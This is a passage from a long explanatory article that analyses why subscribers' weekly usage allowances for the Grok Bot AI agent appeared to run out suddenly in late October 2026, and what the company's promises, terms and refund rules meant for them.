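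"Unsustainably" can only refer to Grok Bot, because the division that sells it was making money. Osmonbekov gives the division's third-quarter revenue as $7.56 billion and its operating profit as $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier. Much of the revenue growth came from renting data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Even if all 800,000 of Grok Bot's paid weekly users had paid $200 a month, they would have brought in only $480 million a quarter, about 6% of the division's revenue, and many were on cheaper plans.

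The rental business may also affect what Musk counts as a cost. He told analysts that SpaceX aims to split its computing power evenly between its own AI products and outside customers, that would-be customers "hounded" the company for capacity, and that contracts were being renewed at higher prices. SpaceX can't rent out a chip while it is running someone's Grok Bot, so "the cost of serving" could mean either the electricity and hardware the agent uses up or the rent SpaceX gives up. Musk didn't specify which, but the lost rent may be considerably more.

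Meta has the same problem with its agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Muse was costly to run, but he emphasized efficiency. Meta expects to get ten times as much out of its computing power within a year. 송 quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying on 28 October that the company's business was expanding from per-seat subscriptions to charging for consumption. Both approaches narrow the gap between cost and revenue without reducing allowances, though customers who pay by consumption may not be better off.

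### What an upgrade would cost

TechSpot doesn't report which plan the second user had or which one Musk meant. On The X Subscription, a Premium subscriber could move to either of two larger plans. The table compares both with Premium, using the company's prices and usage multiples.

| Plan | Price per month | Extra per month | Usage (Premium = 1) | Price per Premium-sized allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
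| Premium | $30 | – | 1 | $30.00 |
| Super | $100 | $70 | 3.75 | $26.67 |
| Ultra | $200 | $170 | 12.5 | $16.00 |

Ultra includes 12.5 times as much usage as Premium for 6.7 times the price, so a subscriber who uses all of it pays slightly more than half as much per unit. But Ultra costs $170 more a month, and it is cheaper per unit used only for subscribers who use more than 53% of its allowance. For Super, the threshold is 89%.

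Someone who runs out after three days of a seven-day week needs about 2.3 Premium allowances. Super would cover that for $100, or about $43 for each Premium-sized allowance used, more than the $30 they paid before. On Ultra, the same person would leave over 80% of the allowance unused.

An upgrade helps the company only if the subscriber doesn't use too much of it. A subscriber who uses the full allowance on Premium and then on Ultra pays 6.7 times as much after upgrading but does 12.5 times as much work. If the cost of serving rises in proportion to usage, the ratio Musk complained about becomes almost twice as bad. The person with 2.3 allowances' worth of work is a much better customer on Ultra, paying 6.7 times as much but costing only 2.3 times as much to serve. Musk's question therefore makes commercial sense for moderately heavy users but very little for the heaviest.

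Premium subscribers could also upgrade to Super, for $70 more a month, to regain at least their old level of use under either of two users' estimates. If the company had halved every plan's allowance, as one user believed, Super would now include nearly 1.9 times the old Premium allowance. If the agent was using up allowances three times as fast, as another estimated, Super would provide 1.25 times as much use as Premium once did. Ultra subscribers would have no larger plan to move to and would have to buy credit.

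### What the company published afterwards

As of early December, no later statement from SpaceXSI explaining the episode is known, nor is any general reset or restoration of limits. The company may still have commented, since Cursor staff often answer questions about Grok Bot deep in forum threads, and the press could easily have missed a short reply there or a line in a changelog.

The company updated several help pages in mid-November, including the one with the warning about routines. Each page shows only the date of its last change, so the warning may well be older than the complaints. The pages explain how to use less, but not whether the allowance had changed.

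The later status notices mostly concern whether the agent was working. The company was investigating errors with Grok Bot at 00:34 UTC on 5 November, according to Pingoru's *Degraded Performance* (2026). IsAIDownNow's *Cursor problems on 26 November 2026* (2026) records another disruption to the agent, lasting 32 minutes. Neither notice mentions allowances. The 10 November notice about missing usage data is more closely related, but it concerns the display rather than the allowance itself.

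송 describes changes that two competitors announced to their own plans during the same weekend. On 30 October Anthropic renamed its largest Max plan Ultra, kept the price at $200 a month and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts, but left the weekly limit unchanged. On 31 October OpenAI told customers in its help centre that from December ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex would draw on the same usage, measured in tokens. OpenAI's customers therefore had a month to prepare, while Grok Bot's subscribers received a twelve-word reply after many of them had already run out of usage.

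## A lower limit, a new way of counting or a faulty meter

The weekly meter presumably shows the result of one division:

percentage used = use counted this week ÷ weekly limit × 100

Doubling the counted usage has the same effect on the meter's percentage as halving the limit, so a reading of 100% alone fits every explanation of the November complaints. But the explanations differ in whose meters should have moved, when, and by how much.

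### A cut to the limit

If the company lowers the limit midway through a subscriber's week, the meter rises at once, even when the agent is idle. Halving the limit doubles the reading, and cutting it to one third triples it. The table is based on the assumption that the display stops at 100%.

| Reading before the cut | Smallest cut that fills the meter | Reading after a halving | Reading after a cut to one third |
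|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 56% | 44% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows use starting percentages that subscribers reported. One user quoted by TechSpot believed the company had halved the cap. Halving it would move a meter from 50% to 100%, and would be more than enough to bring the user who started at 56% to the limit. That user's jump took an hour, which is also consistent with a cut, since the change would appear the next time the display refreshed.

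A jump from 30% to 100% would be much harder to explain this way. The press accounts don't include a starting point that low, but one well-documented case of such a jump would show that neither halving everyone's limit nor cutting it to one third could be the whole explanation.

A uniform cut should also have produced many jumps that stopped short of 100%. If subscribers normally use 60% of their allowance, spread evenly over the week, and their reset days are evenly spread too, one in six will have used more than half the old allowance when the limit is halved. Those subscribers see their meter jump to 100%. The rest see their reading double, then run out a little over a day before the reset. Someone who normally uses 40% never runs out and may not notice the change. A single cut can therefore produce both the sudden jumps and the fast draining, and the people it leaves below 100% have little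 reason to post about it.

The case of DogecoinNorway, who ran out four days early, gives a rough idea of how large a cut would have been. Whenever it took effect, the user's total usage on running out must equal the new limit. If the limit was halved, the user went through half the old allowance in about three days. That is a pace of 117% of the old allowance per week, slightly too fast for someone who normally stayed below 100%. If the limit was cut to one third, the pace was 78%. The larger cut fits better, but people don't work at an even pace, and "four days" may be rounded. If the user ran out after three and a half days, the pace under a halving would be 100%, which very nearly fits.

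The company could instead have introduced a lower limit at each subscriber's next reset. Allowances would then have run out faster, but nobody's meter would have jumped while they weren't using the bot. Cursor's billing system can apply a lower limit before the weekly reset, as it does when a subscriber downgrades.

The limit can also fall for one account without any general cut. If someone has both a Cursor plan and a linked SuperGrok plan, Grok Bot uses whichever grants more, according to Cursor. If a person with Cursor Pro and SuperGrok Heavy downgrades to basic SuperGrok, their limit falls from the highest tier to the lowest. The change can take up to 24 hours, so the meter may jump overnight, well after the downgrade. SpaceXSI had begun offering existing subscribers a switch to its new plans in mid-October, so more people than usual were probably changing plans. This might account for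 a few of the jumps, but it wouldn't explain why many people noticed their usage running out faster in the same week.

### Could the cut have differed by plan?

Lower limits would fit both users' estimates if one plan's limit was cut to a half and the other's to a third. One user estimated that the limit had halved, and the other that the same work used up three times as much of it. A cut could also explain the jump from 30% to 100%, if that subscriber's plan had lost at least 70% of its limit.

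This version can fit almost anything. The reports don't name the plans, so any reading that doesn't fit can be explained by assuming a different cut for that user's plan. It could be tested only if two people on the same plan reported incompatible changes.

The published prices limit how much any cuts could have differed between plans within The X Subscription. Ultra is supposed to include 12.5 times as much usage as Premium. If SpaceXSI had halved Premium's pool and cut Ultra's to one third, Ultra would include only about 8.3 times as much, and the price table would be wrong. For legacy plans, the company had not promised any ratios and used only phrases such as "generous weekly usage". Different cuts are therefore more plausible among the legacy plans, or between those plans and the new ones, than within The X Subscription.

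### A higher price for the same work

SpaceXSI could have left every limit unchanged and counted Grok Bot's work at a higher rate. For someone who keeps giving the agent the same jobs, doubling the rate has the same effect as halving the limit. Cursor already reserves the right to use different rates for different products. Raising Grok Bot's rate would also leave every multiple in the price table correct, including on The X Subscription.

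The change may not affect everyone equally. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, about 84% of the Ultra subscriber's tokens were cache reads. Assuming the rest were new input, a million of these tokens would cost about $0.74 at the listed standard prices for Grok 4.6. If the company charged cache reads at the full input price, they would cost $2, or 2.7 times as much. For a subscriber with only 50% cache reads, the cost would be 1.6 times as high as before.

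So removing one discount could make some people think the company had cut their allowance by almost two thirds, while others noticed a smaller change. Cutting a plan's limit, in contrast, would increase the percentage of the allowance that every kind of work uses by the same factor. There is no evidence that SpaceXSI removed the discount, but the example shows that people could report both "halved" and "three times more expensive" even if the company didn't cut plans by different amounts.

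Cursor's existing surcharges for Fast mode and very long inputs can also double or triple the price of a token. Cursor's servers could have started using these options more often without any change to prices or limits. But users in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* had already found a Fast model in their records by early September, so Fast mode can explain a sudden change in late October only if Grok Bot began using it much more.

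The weekly allowance may also depend on more than tokens, since Cursor measures the free trial's credit in agent steps as well. If so, counting each step for more would mostly affect people whose Bots click through websites. Requests can also start using more tokens. 송's account of Grok's earlier limits cites Basenor's explanation that longer, sharper videos introduced in February greatly increased the tokens used per request.

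A technical failure can have the same effect. Chen (2026), in *xAI Resets Grok Build Beta Usage Limits After Caching Fix*, describes a case from May involving Grok Build, which was then a separate coding tool and not yet the new name for Cursor. After the tool launched in beta on 14 May, users complained that they were reaching their limits too quickly. xAI traced the problem to inefficient caching, improved the caching and restored the full allowance on all accounts on 26 May.

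When caching fails, the model has to process old text as if it were new. The same job can then use up several times more of the user's limit even though the meter is counting correctly. The job also costs the company more to serve, so Musk's remark about costs would be true here too. But the company named the fault and reset everyone's usage in May, and it did neither in November. That makes a second caching failure less likely, though the company may have fixed one without announcing it.

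None of this moves an idle meter unless the company applies the new rate to past use. If it does, the jump depends on the subscriber's mix of tokens earlier in the week. Without the cache discount, a meter at 50% would rise past 100% for someone with the September subscriber's mix, but only to 80% for someone whose tokens were half cache reads and half new input.

It is unknown whether the system can reprice a week in this way. Cursor's dashboard lists token costs for individual requests, as a staff member explained in *I’ve been experiencing an issue for the past few weeks*. That suggests the system sets the cost of each request when it records it, so a new price would affect only later work. A higher rate would therefore explain the idle jumps less well than a lower limit does, though it explains the fast draining equally well.

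### Moving Grok Bot into the shared pool

If Grok Bot moved from a separate allowance to The X Subscription's shared pool, the week's coding, chats and images would suddenly count toward the same limit.

Even so, combining two allowances doesn't by itself push the meter to 100%. Suppose Grok Bot has an allowance of 100 units, of which 50 are used, and Cursor and the Grok apps share another 100, also half used. If the company combines both the usage and the allowances, the meter shows 100 units out of 200, which is still 50%. It reaches 100% only if the company adds Grok Bot's 50 used units to the other pool without making that pool larger. A merger that keeps both allowances in full gives a reading between the two old ones, so a merger can push the meter above both only if it also reduces the total allowance.

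A shared pool can also lower a reading. One SuperGrok Heavy subscriber in *Grok Bot Ultra users* had used 70% of the Grok Bot allowance after two and a half days but only 6% of the SuperGrok allowance, so fully merging the two would have lowered that person's Grok Bot reading. Few other deliberate changes could raise some users' readings and lower others' at the same time.

The date the rule took effect is hard to establish. SpaceXSI's announcement of 12 October described a pool of Grok model usage shared "across Grok and Cursor". It listed the Grok apps, the Grok tab on X and Cursor as covered by the pool. Grok Bot was part of the subscription, but the announcement didn't mention it in connection with the pool.

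A copy of Cursor's *Plans and billing* saved on 25 October has no mention of The X Subscription or a shared pool. In that version, Cursor described Grok Bot's weekly usage only for the older plans and linked accounts. A copy saved on 3 November has a new section, in which Cursor wrote that Grok Bot "draws from the same weekly pool as Cursor and the Grok apps". If both copies were current when saved, Cursor added the rule to the page between those dates, a nine-day period that includes the weekend of the complaints.

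The first copy may have been out of date, though. It came from a secondary address of Cursor's website, and its text may have been written before the date it was saved. Cursor had updated the page quickly before. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026), a log of changes to the help pages, records an edit about Grok Bot's metering on 21 August, the day the company added the agent to more plans. At that speed, the October rule would have appeared on the page around 12 October. The safest conclusion is that Cursor published it between 12 October and 3 November.

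Even an exact date for the wording wouldn't show when the billing system began applying the rule. If Grok Bot shared the pool from the start, subscribers would have seen the effect when they switched plans. The jumps on Halloween weekend would then have to come from people who switched that weekend. The press accounts don't mention anyone who did, and existing subscribers could keep their old plans.

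The alternative is that Grok Bot had a separate allowance on the new plans for the first weeks and joined the shared pool around 31 October. The announcement's wording is consistent with this, but no direct evidence supports it. The move would have affected people who used Cursor or the Grok apps a lot, but legacy subscribers would have noticed no change.

TechSpot's account includes people who reached 100% without using AI agents. A shared pool fits this better than a simple cut to the limit does, because they may have filled the meter with ordinary chats.

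### Work in the background

A Bot can use the allowance while its owner sleeps, so some of the meters that seemed to rise without use may have been recording an agent's work. A routine that runs every 15 minutes starts 32 times in eight hours. To raise the meter to 100% in that time, each run would have to use about 1.6 percentage points if the meter started at 50%, or about 2.2 if it started at 30%.

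Whether that is realistic depends on the plan. The September Ultra subscriber used 284 million tokens while the meter rose 34 points, or roughly 8.4 million tokens per point. At that rate, 1.6 points is about 13 million tokens, and 2.2 points is about 18 million. A routine that checks an inbox shouldn't need nearly that many. To reach 13 million, it would have to make 130 model calls of 100,000 tokens each every 15 minutes.

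Ultra's allowance is 12.5 times that of the smaller Premium plan on The X Subscription. If the September subscriber's allowance was also 12.5 times Premium's, 1.6 points on Premium is only about a million tokens. A routine running in a long conversation could use that many in ten calls of 100,000 tokens each, particularly if it opens several web pages each time. This comparison is rough because the September subscriber was on the old Cursor Ultra plan, and the two Ultra allowances may differ.

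The rise from 56% to 100% in one hour is harder to explain by a routine like this. Each of the four runs in that hour would have to use 11 percentage points of the limit, which is more than 7 million tokens even on the smaller plan. Event triggers or several Bots working in parallel are more likely causes.

At 1.6 points a run, a routine that runs every 15 minutes uses the whole weekly allowance in about 16 hours, so the routine must have been new or have suddenly started using more of the allowance. Two Bots that kept triggering each other with messages could cause such an increase without a new schedule.

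Background work should produce jumps on different accounts at different times, so it doesn't explain why people complained together on one weekend, unless Musk's reply drew attention to cases that occur every week. That is possible for the two posts that Сизов links to, but DogecoinNorway had already referred to many people running out. Background work is therefore a good explanation for individual jumps but a poor one for the whole episode.

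The jumps could also have had a common trigger. SpaceXSI reported trouble with automations, cloud agents and Grok Bot early on 31 October. If the system repeatedly restarted failed jobs and counted every attempt towards the limit, many agents could have used extra allowance on the same day. This is a guess, because the status notice doesn't mention repeated runs.

### A meter that falls behind

Cursor users complained about sudden jumps long before Grok Bot existed. Their complaints were about the meter for monthly model usage in Cursor's code editor, but Cursor's billing system also handles Grok Bot on legacy plans.

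Harvard_Chong's *Usage Limits Bug* describes a case from the spring in which the usage indicator stayed at 68% through several days of heavy use, then jumped to 100% when the allowance ran out. Cursor staff called this a "known display lag". The percentage in the editor could freeze while the servers kept counting, so the allowance really was gone. Staff recommended checking the web dashboard, or reloading the editor window to refresh the number.

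*I've been experiencing an issue for the past few weeks*, from April, describes a meter that stayed around 60% and then moved to about 90%. A staff member attributed this to periodic updates and rounding. Rounding to whole numbers can hide less than one percentage point, so almost all of a 30-point jump must come from the delay between updates.

*API usage increases when Cursor is idle* is the closest match to the idle reports. Its poster recorded a video of the meter rising from 5% to 7% several minutes after the last request had finished, and believed that Cursor was using the quota twice as fast as a month earlier for the same work. Staff thought the rise was most likely a delayed display of earlier work. They suggested that a switch to a more expensive model might explain the faster use, and that the request log would show whether anything had run during the idle period.

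Two points is far less than 50, but the jumps of 32 and about 30 points in the other threads are large enough to make a delay in the meter a serious possible explanation for the November reports. A person might use Grok Bot heavily on Saturday while the meter stays at 50%, then find it at 100% on Sunday morning. The jump would look like overnight use even if the agent had finished its work on Saturday evening.

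Delay can explain the jump only if real work had used the missing half of the allowance shortly before. It couldn't by itself produce such a jump for someone who had barely used the agent that week. Delay also doesn't change how much work fits into a week, except that charges from the end of one week might reach the system after the reset and count against the next week's allowance. It is therefore a much better explanation for jumps while the agent was idle than for DogecoinNorway running out early.

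### Double counting and wrong displays

Double counting would drain an allowance twice as fast, just as halving the limit would. Cursor staff denied double counting in one case. In *Web agents consume both Cursor models and other models spending*, a user gave a web agent a task with Grok 4.6 and found usage under both of Cursor's monthly pools. A staff member said that the agent could start helpers that used other models, and that the billing system charged those separate calls to the other pool.

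That is a reasonable explanation for two entries in two pools. It doesn't rule out a request being counted twice against Grok Bot's weekly allowance, but nobody has published a November usage log with the same request listed twice.

The display can also be wrong while the count is right. *Usage percentage displayed in agent window is incorrect* describes an editor in which the percentage beside the agent differed from the figures in the usage window. The poster thought the problem was new because the two had matched until recently.

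Fluctuating meters would be the clearest sign of such an error. A deliberate cut to the limit or background work would raise readings and keep them there, but a display that alternates between old and new data could show 60%, then 100%, then 60% again. However, there is little evidence that any meter fluctuated, and the 1 November notice about the billing dashboard doesn't mention wrong percentages.

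If a subscriber has no credits or paid extra usage and the Bot still accepts new work when the meter shows 100%, the display is probably wrong. If the Bot has stopped, the servers have also counted the allowance as used up. DogecoinNorway's request for a reset suggests that this user had really run out.

### The case of the missing $275

The strongest evidence that Grok Bot's billing could go wrong comes from the weeks after its launch. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a user called zayadur reported losing $275 in credits that should have been available only after the weekly allowance ran out.

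Before trying the agent, zayadur had used up the monthly pool for other companies' models and about 60% of the pool for Cursor's own. On a Friday, zayadur then started several long Grok Bot tasks to run over the weekend and didn't use Cursor. By the end of Saturday, about $150 of the credit was left. The usage list alternated between a version of Claude Opus 5 and a Fast version of Grok 4.6, neither of which zayadur had been using in Cursor. At first, zayadur thought someone had broken into the account.

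Another user in the thread had the same problem with the weekly meter at only 38%. Grok Bot had run 52 million tokens through Claude Opus on that account.

In the reply quoted earlier, a Cursor staff member initially called this ordinary spillover after usage reached 100% and ruled out a metering error. When someone pointed to the case at 38%, the staff member declined to judge it without seeing the account, but insisted that zayadur's allowance had run out first.

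According to zayadur, the credits ran down while the weekly meter was still rising. About $100 had gone by the time the meter reached 75%, and the whole balance was gone when it reached 100%. The staff member later accepted this and withdrew the first explanation, then suggested that cloud agents, automatic code reviews or an expensive editor setting called Max mode could have caused the drain, because they charge credits directly, while Grok Bot's own helpers use the weekly allowance. But zayadur had reported using none of those features.

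The public discussion never established the cause. Support had answered zayadur's request with an AI-generated message, and the staff member promised that a person would review the account. Another participant later wrote that the company had fixed the problem "few days ago". Zayadur, who had cancelled the subscription, replied that the $275 was still missing.

A charge to the wrong pool would explain most of what zayadur saw. If the system counted Grok Bot's calls to Claude as ordinary use of other companies' models, the charges would have gone to credits because that monthly pool was already used up. The Cursor staff reply to snowmead supports this, because it listed Grok Bot among the uses that drew on that pool. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, another user reported charges outside the weekly allowance when the meter showed only 30%.

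The weekly meter may have missed some of Grok Bot's work in this case, which doesn't show that it ran too fast. Correcting that error could have made allowances run out faster, because calls that used to count against another pool would now count against the weekly one. To subscribers, the fix would look like a lower limit. However, the forum comment about a fix appears to date from September, which is too early to explain a sudden change at the end of October unless the company made further corrections later.

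The case is a reason to doubt any assurance that the billing must have been right. Staff ruled out an error before they had the facts straight, and users had to correct them with their own records. In the other thread, staff also had to withdraw their advice that a $0 spending limit would protect credits. These were honest corrections, but they show that even Cursor's employees found the rules hard to apply.

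### Which records would settle it

A lower limit explains the most reports with the fewest assumptions. It can make usage drain faster everywhere and cause idle jumps for people who were already past a certain point. A higher rate for Grok Bot explains the reports nearly as well if the idle jumps have another cause, such as delayed readings or forgotten routines. Musk's remark about costs doesn't favor either explanation, because both changes would reduce the work included in a subscription.

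A subscriber could distinguish between these explanations by recording the meter twice, with timestamps, and exporting the usage data each time. If the meter rose but the exports listed the same requests, each counted for the same amount of usage, the limit must have fallen or the display must have changed. If the old requests now counted for more, the company had changed how it counted past use. New entries from overnight would suggest background work, while new entries with earlier timestamps would suggest a delay in recording usage.

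Readings that stayed below 100% after a jump would be useful. If one idle account went from 20% to 40% and another on the same plan went from 35% to 70%, a halved limit would be the simplest explanation. The published jumps all ended at 100%, so they show only the minimum size of the change.

| Explanation | Fast draining | Jump while idle | Movement up and down | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
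| Lower limit | Yes | Yes, if the cut came during the week | Only if the company reversed it | Two readings with no new usage between them |
| Higher rate for the same work | Yes | Only if applied to past use | Only if some rates also fell | Cost of similar requests before and after |
| Move to the shared pool | Yes, for people who also use Cursor or Grok | Yes, at the time of the move | Yes, between different accounts | Plan, date of switch and usage by product |
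| Background work | Yes | Only if the Bot was secretly busy | No | Overnight runs and usage by Bot |
| Delayed readings | Little effect over a full week | Yes, after earlier heavy use | No | Time of each request and time it appeared |
| Double counting | Yes | Only if duplicates arrived late | Only if the company corrected them | Duplicate request entries |
| Display error | No | Yes | Yes | App and dashboard readings taken together |

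## What subscribers had been promised and why some called it a "rug pull"

In a cryptocurrency rug pull, the people behind a new token talk up its value, then disappear with the buyers' money, leaving the buyers with a token nobody wants. The phrase now also covers milder cases, and 송 explains it to Korean readers as a sudden withdrawal of benefits.

TechSpot found that many Grok Bot subscribers were using the term "indirect rug pull", and some were angry that nobody had told them about a cut beforehand. "Indirect" presumably refers to the unchanged price. Someone who pays $30 a month and gets half as much work done is in effect paying $60 for the old amount. If they get a third as much done, they are in effect paying $90, which is what the Reddit user meant by calling the agent three times more expensive.

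The price stayed the same, and there is no sign that the company warned anyone. The allowance probably shrank, though that is less certain. The comparison with fraud is overstated, because the agent kept working and people on monthly plans could leave within weeks. "Shrinkflation", meaning a smaller packet at the old price, would be a more accurate term.

Another version of the charge is that subscriptions were priced too low to last. About 74 minutes after Musk's reply, Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, warned people enjoying subsidised AI subscriptions to prepare for a rug pull, according to 송. Masad named no company, but Musk had come close to admitting such a subsidy when he called the agent's costs unsustainable.

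### The promises of 12 October

When SpaceXSI launched The X Subscription, it said each comparable new tier would provide "more usage-per-dollar than the plan it replaces". It also said each plan would include at least twice as much coding usage, on the company's own models, as the comparable Cursor plan. It told existing subscribers that "Nothing changes" and that they could either move to a new plan or keep their "current plan, price, and features".

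All but the last of these claims compare one allowance with another, so they remain true if the company cuts both by the same percentage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old $30 plan included 100 units and its $30 replacement included 200. If the company halves both, the new plan still offers twice as much per dollar as the old one, but its buyers now get only the 100 units that the old plan used to include.

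The table shows which claims would survive three different cuts.

| Claim | Every allowance halved | Only the new plans halved | Only the legacy plans halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium, Super and Ultra include 4, 15 and 50 times Plus | True | True | True |
| More usage per dollar than the plan replaced | True | True only if the new plan had offered more than twice as much | True |
| At least twice the coding usage of the comparable Cursor plan | True | True only if it had offered at least four times as much | True |
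| Nothing changes for existing subscribers | False | True | False |

Cutting only the legacy plans would even make the new ones look better by comparison. Subscribers could not check the first three claims without absolute amounts.

More "usage per dollar" also doesn't guarantee more total usage. Premium costs $30 and combines the benefits of three subscriptions that used to cost $90 together. If someone with all three had 90 units of usage, 31 units on Premium would be more per dollar. The subscriber would get about a third of the usage for a third of the price, which is fair enough.

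The assurance to existing subscribers is the best support for the rug-pull charge. If the company reduced a legacy allowance at the end of October, it did so less than three weeks after writing that nothing would change. SpaceXSI could reasonably answer that the assurance was about the launch of the new plans and didn't guarantee the old ones forever. It would be less convincing to argue that the company promised to preserve only the plan, price and features, not usage, because the amount of weekly usage is the only difference Cursor lists for Grok Bot between the legacy Pro, Pro+ and Ultra plans.

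### Why subscribers expected more

The company had told customers for months that their usage would go further. According to the website Basenor, as cited by 송, Musk publicly promised in May to raise image and video limits after customers complained about them. By late June, paying subscribers were reporting lower limits instead.

xAI gave a similar assurance about SuperGrok's weekly pool. Its *FAQ*, last updated on 6 July, told subscribers that "for most usage patterns" they would be able to go longer before reaching a limit. That update came five weeks before Grok Bot existed, so the assurance does not cover the agent. xAI also warned on the page that products would use up the pool at different rates.

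In two posts late on 31 August, Musk then announced upgrades to Grok Bot, including automatic token optimization, which he said was coming "soon". Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper* (2026) took this to mean lower costs for users, but acknowledged that there was no launch date. For someone on a fixed monthly plan, "cheaper" could only mean that the allowance would last longer. Musk hadn't necessarily promised that, because using fewer tokens also lowers the company's costs, and it could keep the whole saving by reducing allowances at the same time.

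Resets can have the same effect on expectations. DogecoinNorway's request on 1 November was not far-fetched, because a general reset had followed the caching fault in May and referral resets were on offer. After a late reset nearly doubles one week's usage, the next ordinary week can feel like a cut even if the limit is the same.

### What the terms allowed

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers, last updated on 27 October, allowed the company to introduce rate limits at its "sole discretion" to suit its computing resources or usage needs. The company could also modify all or part of the service for business or financial reasons, or for no reason where the law permitted. Neither clause required advance notice.

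For price increases, by contrast, the company must give reasonable notice, and the new price applies only from the next renewal, so that customers who object can cancel first. Doubling a plan's price and halving its usage limit both double the cost of a unit of work, but only the price increase triggers this protection. The strongest argument for calling the change "indirect" is that the company could raise the effective price in a way that its own rules on price changes don't cover.

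Musk's posts don't help subscribers much, because the terms exclude "any statements or comments" exchanged between customers and the company's employees or representatives. That wording appears to cover a remark by Musk to a user on X, and perhaps Cursor staff's replies in the forum.

Which contract applies depends on the plan. For The X Subscription, the general terms refer customers to separate Bundled Subscription Terms, which may add other rules. Cursor has its own terms for the plans it sells. People who get Grok Bot through X Premium+ bought that plan from X. In its purchaser terms for customers outside Europe, X (2025) promises reasonable advance notice of material price changes but reserves the right to withdraw features "with or without notice". The two companies therefore make the same distinction between changes to price and changes to service.

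European customers have somewhat more protection. SpaceXSI needs a "reasonable and valid basis" to modify the service for them, though its examples of such a basis include changed financial circumstances, so high running costs might well qualify. Consumers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland can also withdraw within 14 days of entering into the contract and get a refund for the current term. On 1 November that covered those who had signed up since about 18 October, but the earliest buyers of the new plans had narrowly missed the deadline.

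### What a subscriber at 100% could do

Subscribers could wait for the weekly reset at no charge, but the agent would not run until then. They might still have had the free chatbot, because xAI told SuperGrok subscribers in July that they would keep the free tier's chat and voice limits after using up their pool.

Buying more usage was quick but could be expensive. xAI had warned SuperGrok customers that extra credits cost more per action than the usage included in a plan. The Cursor Pro user who tried to work out the weekly allowance roughly estimated it at $200 at list prices. If that was right, buying half a week's allowance would cost about $100, as much as a month of Super.

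An upgrade could also cost more than the difference between the two plans' monthly prices. On the legacy individual plans, Cursor bases the credit for the old plan on the share of included usage that remains, not the time left in the month. Someone who has used all of it pays the full price of the larger plan, according to Cursor's *Refunds*. The page doesn't specify whether the weekly Grok Bot allowance counts toward the credit or only the monthly pools for other Cursor use.

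Cancelling stops future charges, and the subscriber keeps access until the end of the paid period. Getting a refund for that period is much harder, and the rules depend on who took the payment.

| Where the subscriber paid | Who handles the refund | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's website, legacy individual plan | Cursor | Charge made within 14 days, and no use of the plan in that billing period |
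| SuperGrok on the web or through Google Play | SpaceXSI | Request form, then a review |
| X Premium+ from X, outside Europe | X | Payments final unless the law requires a refund |
| Apple's App Store | Apple | Apple's own process |
| The X Subscription on the web | SpaceXSI | A separate page on invoices and refunds |

Cursor's rule hardly helps with this complaint, because a subscriber who has just used 100% of the Grok Bot allowance has presumably used the subscription and so doesn't qualify. The same rule applies to annual plans, so annual subscribers are committed for the rest of the year. "Rug pull" is less of an exaggeration for them, since they had paid far ahead for an allowance that the company could change at any time.

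The one exception is that a legacy subscriber who switches to The X Subscription automatically gets a refund for the unused time on the old plan. Ten days into a 30-day period, that would be about two-thirds of the price, while cancelling without switching would return nothing. Cursor bills any outstanding on-demand usage before the switch goes through. Customers who bought Cursor through Apple have to cancel and request their refund there.

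In either system, Cursor doesn't refund on-demand usage consumed by Grok Bot or prepaid credit already spent, and it doesn't restore used trial credit. So a subscriber who paid to finish a job on Sunday couldn't get that money back on Monday by arguing that the allowance should have lasted longer. Cursor does invite customers to ask support about charges that look wrong, and its policy doesn't affect their rights under consumer law.

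### Lawsuits and regulators

TechSpot mentions no lawsuit or complaint to a regulator over the Grok Bot limits. It links to an earlier story about subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, but that case concerns antitrust law and an alleged slowdown in AI development.

If no subscribers sued, that would be little evidence of whether they had a good case. Under SpaceXSI's terms, customers waive class actions against it, Cursor, X and SpaceX where the law allows, and most disputes must go to courts in two Texas counties. A Premium subscriber who lost half a month's usage lost $15 worth of service. Hardly anyone would sue alone in Texas for that, and the terms generally cap damages at $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater.

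A complaint to a regulator costs less, and the terms direct Californians to a complaints unit in the state's Department of Consumer Affairs. A complaint there would be stronger if it were about the October assurance rather than the size of the allowance, because SpaceXSI never promised a number of tokens.

### The case for the company

The lack of a token quota also helps SpaceXSI in a fairer way. A quota would mean little to most people, and nobody who reached the limit on 1 November could cite a figure that the company had failed to deliver.

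A fixed price also encourages heavy use. SpaceXSI advertised "AI teammates" that keep working in the background, and some customers reasonably kept them working around the clock. Limiting that work is arguably fairer than raising the price for everyone.

None of this explains why SpaceXSI didn't announce the cut in advance. A weekly allowance already limits the rush of heavy use that a company might fear after such an announcement. Giving a week's notice would have meant keeping the old limits for at most about one more week, and customers would have had time to pause routines they could do without.

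### How other companies handled it

OpenAI gave its Plus, Pro and Business customers a month's warning that ChatGPT and Codex would share one allowance. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* says that "Instant" chats don't use any of it and that most users shouldn't have to wait for resets more often than before. But Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users starting* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the size of the new limits by 25 November.

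A second OpenAI change, in late November, is closer to what Grok Bot users described. The company emailed Codex users that it had been undercounting usage for some requests to two GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, they would reach their limits sooner at the same price, and the email gave no figures, according to Gupta (2026) in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT und Codex teilen sich bald ein Limit* on 26 November that the change took effect that day. Customers therefore had little or no time to prepare, but they learned that the cause was a metering error and which models it affected.

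On 30 October, Anthropic removed a limit, which benefited its customers. The affected plan was formerly called Max 20x, which is also a multiple, so SpaceXSI is not the only company to use relative figures.

| Change | Did customers get notice? | Did they get an explanation? | Did they get a figure for the new allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot, around 31 October | No known notice | A remark about costs, after complaints | No |
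| OpenAI's shared allowance, from December | About a month | Yes | Not by 25 November |
| OpenAI's metering correction, late November | Little or none | Yes, by email | No |
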